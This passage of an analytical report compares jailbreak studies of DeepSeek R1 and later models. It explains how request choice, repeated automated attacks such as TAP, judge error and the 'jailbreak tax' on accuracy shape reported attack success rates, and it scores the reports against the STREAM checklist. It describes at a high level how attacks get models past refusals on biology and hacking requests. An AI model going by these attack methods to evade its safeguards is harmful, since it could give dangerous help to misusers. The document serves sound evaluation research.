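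| DeepSeek (no filter) | 1,120 of its own | Randomly chosen jailbreaks | Unsafe content | GPT-4o, with a sample checked by people | None reported | 85.9% |

### How R1 scored both 13 and 100 percent

Marjanović and colleagues found a rate of 46 percent for direct chemical and biological requests, which helps explain the gap between Enkrypt AI's 13 percent and Cisco's 100 percent. Cisco's attack succeeded on every such request in its sample. If the requests in these two studies were similar, the attack raised the rate by about 54 percentage points. If Enkrypt AI also asked its questions directly, the remaining 33 points would come from differences in requests and judges.

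This is a rough estimate. With only 28 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 66 percent, not exactly 46, so the attack could account for 34 to 72 of the 87 points. Cisco also used a different judge from Marjanović and colleagues, which may explain some of the 54 points attributed to the attack.

The choice of requests alone can change a rate by more than 50 points. In the same test by Marjanović and colleagues, R1 gave harmful answers to 5 percent of the harassment requests and 59 percent of the misinformation ones. Two 2026 tests of DeepSeek's V4 models differed even more. V4-Pro refused every direct request in *Security Stress Test*, but V4-flash refused fewer than 5 percent of 40 direct requests about biology in *BioRT-Bench*, which Ahamed, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), a student team, produced during a 72-hour hackathon. The requests may not explain the whole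 gap, because the models were different. But the students deliberately wrote their requests in abstract terms, and some concerned laboratory methods that also have legitimate uses, so a model trained to refuse obviously malicious questions could easily answer them.

Some collections contain requests that hardly anyone would call harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. Harmless requests like these raise the attack success rate.

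The number of attempts matters at least as much. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by a Microsoft team, discusses a study that reported success rates of 89 percent for one attack and 31 percent for another. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. The Microsoft team also put the 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and got at least one successful response for 83 percent of them. Earlier researchers had reported 31 percent for single attempts on the same model, though with a different judge.

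Repetition could, in theory, turn Enkrypt AI's result into Cisco's. Suppose that every attempt on every request had an independent 13 percent chance of success. The chance of succeeding at least once on all 50 requests, with *n* attempts at each, would be

(1 − 0.87ⁿ)⁵⁰

This passes one half at 31 attempts. An automated attack can easily make that many, but Cisco did not publish how many it made. The calculation assumes that all requests are equally difficult. If R1 always answered 13 percent of them and always refused the rest, repetition would not help. Cisco's extra attempts must have used new wordings, because it ran every model at temperature 0.

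The judge is the third difference. If α is the true share of harmful answers, the expected attack success rate is

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

where *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. The judge's mistakes fall differently, so one model appears to have a rate of 60 percent and the other 46 percent. The 60 percent is what a judge would report if it caught 90 percent of the harmful answers and miscounted 30 percent of the harmless ones. For the other model, the corresponding shares would be 76 and 16 percent.

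A judge would have to count every harmless answer as harmful to turn a true rate of 13 percent into 100 percent. Software that only looks for refusals would do this if R1 never refused but usually gave vague answers. The judge alone could in principle explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much less, because Cisco also had people check the results, and Enkrypt AI's bar for harm looks low if a textbook explanation was enough to meet it.

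Ahamed and colleagues recorded whether the model refused each direct request, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how specific and actionable it was, with refusals scoring 0. Because both measures cover the same answers, the results show the effect of changing only the rule for what counts as harm.

| Model | Requests not refused | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 0.15 |
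| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 0.16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | over 95% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4-flash | over 95% | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4 looks noticeably worse than Claude by refusal count, but their scores are almost identical because many of GPT-5.4's answers contained little that a person could use.

Cisco and Enkrypt AI used different requests, attacks and judges, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to their different results. Finding out would require putting one set of requests to R1 with and without an attack and having two judges score every answer, which would give four rates instead of one. Marjanović and colleagues came closest to this, but they did not give separate jailbreak results for chemistry and biology.

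### Five definitions of a harmful answer

The testers' rules form a ladder, on which each level asks for more evidence than the one below it.

| Level | What the tester must establish | What this takes | Probes of R1 that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compliant reply | The model went along with the request | A search for refusals | Cisco, Anthropic, CAISI |
| 2. Specific content | The answer contains relevant harmful detail | A judge who reads the content | The FlagEval team, and less clearly Marjanović and colleagues, Arrieta and colleagues, DeepSeek, Enkrypt AI, the other security firms and the Journal |
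| 3. Correct reply | The detail is right | An expert or an answer key | None |
| 4. Correct and hard to find | A search engine or textbook would not easily supply it | An expert and a thorough search | None |
| 5. Measured uplift | People do better with the model than without it | A trial with a comparison group | None |

Several placements at the second level are generous. Llama Guard labels an answer as harmful without measuring how much detail it contains, and KELA published none of the answer it obtained about toxins. CAISI may have examined the content of R1-0528's answers more closely than its announcement suggests.

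Anthropic's test is hard to assign to a level. The company asked for information that is hard to find, which belongs at the fourth level, but it published only refusal results for those 24 questions. It measured R1's accuracy in separate biology tests, where the model scored badly, so the results don't show whether R1 answered the dangerous questions correctly.

Enkrypt AI acknowledged this gap in the web version of its report, which lists "confabulation" (false statements that a model presents as fact) as "Not Tested". A reader of Cisco's post also wondered whether DeepSeek's answers to illegal questions were correct, which the post does not address.

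Reaching the third and fourth levels takes a lot of expert time. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, ran a pilot with 1,010 questions about bacterial weapons and an open model that they chose not to name. Fifteen specialists, some in microbiology and others in biosecurity or terrorist operations, each read about 200 to 400 of the answers. They rated every answer on five scales:

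- **Accuracy:** whether it was technically or operationally correct.
- **Completeness:** how much of the task it covered, whether or not it was accurate.
- **Novelty:** how creative it was compared with existing knowledge.
- **Likelihood of acceptance:** whether an ordinary user would take the answer or look elsewhere.
- **Safety:** how dangerous it would be to publish.

Accuracy and completeness need separate scores because an answer can be right about every step it mentions but leave out a crucial one. The researchers also removed obviously nonsensical answers before the experts began. In a few cases, the model had confused the bacterium Brucella with Brussels sprouts and answered about the vegetable. A program that checked only for refusals would have counted those answers as successful attacks.

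Ackerman and colleagues complain that existing tests measure almost exclusively whether a model gives right answers and neglect uplift. The probes of R1 stopped short of checking whether its answers were right. Even the specialists' ratings are opinions about how useful an answer would be, so they do not reach the fifth level, which requires watching people try to use the model.

### How far to trust an automatic judge

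Most published comparisons check automatic judges against ordinary human labels, as HarmBench did. Ahamed and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.846 between StrongREJECT's scores and human labels, where 1 would be perfect. That is good for general requests, but a person without training in chemistry can miss the same errors as the software, and high agreement between the two would not reveal this.

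There is much less evidence on specialist biological answers. Ahamed and colleagues adapted StrongREJECT for biology and admit that they never compared their version with expert ratings. They suggest starting with 50 to 100 hand-labelled answers. They also used DeepSeek V4-flash, one of the four models under test, as the judge, and language models tend to mark their own answers leniently.

A judge can also be less reliable on some models than on others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. R1 could cause similar problems because it writes out long reasoning that may discuss a harmful request before declining it. None of the early testers reported how often their judge was wrong about R1 in particular.

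Experts are a better standard, but they are expensive and they disagree too. Anthropic, for example, had difficulty marking its biological weapons questions consistently. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) also point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even if an expert finds a jailbroken model's bomb design poor, nobody knows whether the model could have produced a better one without the jailbreak.

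### Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

Nikolić and colleagues got around both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the results. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

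The calculation leaves out refusals, so a failed jailbreak does not count as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94 percent of a set of school mathematics problems right. The most damaging jailbreak in that experiment had a tax of 91 percent, which reduced the model's accuracy to about 8 percent. Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored its accuracy, which shows that the model could still solve the problems.

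The tax was highest for attacks in which a program keeps rewording the request. These included Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Cisco's researchers say they built on for their test of R1. Nikolić and colleagues also tried TAP on Claude 3.5 Haiku, relying on the model's own safeguards. They rewrote mathematics problems to mention weapons or drugs so that Claude would refuse most of them. TAP got answers more than 99 percent of the time, but across the attacks they tried on Claude, accuracy fell by as much as 26 percent. An almost perfect attack success rate can therefore include many wrong answers. This may be true of Cisco's 100 percent rate, but nobody has measured the tax for its attack on R1.

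Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable Claude models from Anthropic lost clearly less. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent. The two findings do not clearly conflict, because Nikolić and colleagues compared different sizes of one older model, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared several newer models and counted each jailbreak's best result from ten ways of asking. A determined attacker would also try several ways of asking, so Zhu and colleagues' method is probably closer to real misuse.

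In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken.

Neither academic study included R1. Its low scores on Anthropic's pathogen tests suggest that it was closer to the weaker models, whose answers lost the most quality under jailbreaks. This is a reason to doubt the quality of R1's jailbroken answers, but not that of its answers to direct requests, which involve no jailbreak.

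Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8 percent on a test that required a lot of reasoning and by 12.0 percent on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly require recall. A jailbroken model may therefore state individual facts correctly but make mistakes when combining them into a plan. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

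### The STREAM checklist

Better reporting would have settled many of the questions about the early probes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, each worth one point if fully met and half a point if partly met. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so 22 apply to a test without a human comparison group.

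STREAM's first version is meant for developers' reports on question-and-answer tests, and it states that it is not sufficient for red teaming. It also did not exist in January 2025, so it is somewhat unfair to hold Cisco and Enkrypt AI to it, but it is still a useful list of what a reader needs to know. The marks below follow the short questions in its summary. The Anthropic column covers the 24-question test and gives credit for anything in the company's four public statements, although STREAM normally requires everything to be in one document.

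| STREAM item | Cisco | Enkrypt AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat relevance** | | | |
| Capability and threat explained | No | Partly | Partly |
| Results that would indicate danger or safety | No | No | Partly |
| Example question and answer | No | Yes | No |
| **Construction and grading** | | | |
| Number of questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer format and scoring | Partly | No | Partly |
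| Origin and checking of the grading criteria | No | No | No |
| Description of the graders | No | No | No |
| Grading process | Partly | No | No |
| Agreement between graders | No | No | No |
| **How the model was tested** | | | |
| Exact model versions | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Safeguards active during the test | Partly | No | No |
| Methods used to draw out the model's abilities | Partly | No | No |
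| **Results** | | | |
| Main statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | No | No | No |
| Results under other conditions | No | No | No |
| **Comparison** | | | |
| Reason for having no human comparison | No | No | No |
| Another point of comparison | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **Interpretation** | | | |
| Conclusions tied to the evidence | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| What would prove the conclusions wrong | No | No | No |
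| Predictions about future models | No | No | Partly |
| Time to study results before release | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Disagreements about the results | No | No | No |
| **Points out of 21** | **6.5** | **4** | **6.5** |

Another marker's scores could easily differ by a point or two, so the equal scores for Cisco and Anthropic mean little. It is more informative that none of the three testers described its graders, gave a margin of error or reported results under different conditions.

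McCaslin and colleagues also allow testers to keep sensitive details secret. A tester can redact most of an example, or show the details to an independent body and publish that body's statement about them.

STREAM assesses how well a test is reported and leaves readers to judge the test's quality, so even a simple count of refusals could receive full marks if it were described perfectly.

### The GLM-5.2 assessment

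CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a better example than any of the early reports on R1. It reports separately how often the model answered sensitive biological questions when asked directly and when prompted with a public jailbreak. GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models in both cases, but it seemed moderately resistant to the jailbreaks. A single attack success rate would have hidden this difference, as well as the opposite pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused direct requests but answered under almost every jailbreak.

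CAISI also reported that it ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding filters, and tested the American ones through their developers' services with the usual filters on. This makes clear that the comparison is between unfiltered models and filtered services, which was hard to tell from the early tests of R1. CAISI warned that the Chinese developers' own services might give different results.

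The form of a request made a large difference in the same assessment's hacking tests. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI gave it the task of building a working attack on a piece of software.

CAISI kept the biology test's questions private and did not say how many there were, though it gave the number for hacking. The test did not assess accuracy, so it is on the second level of the ladder, the same as the best of the R1 probes.
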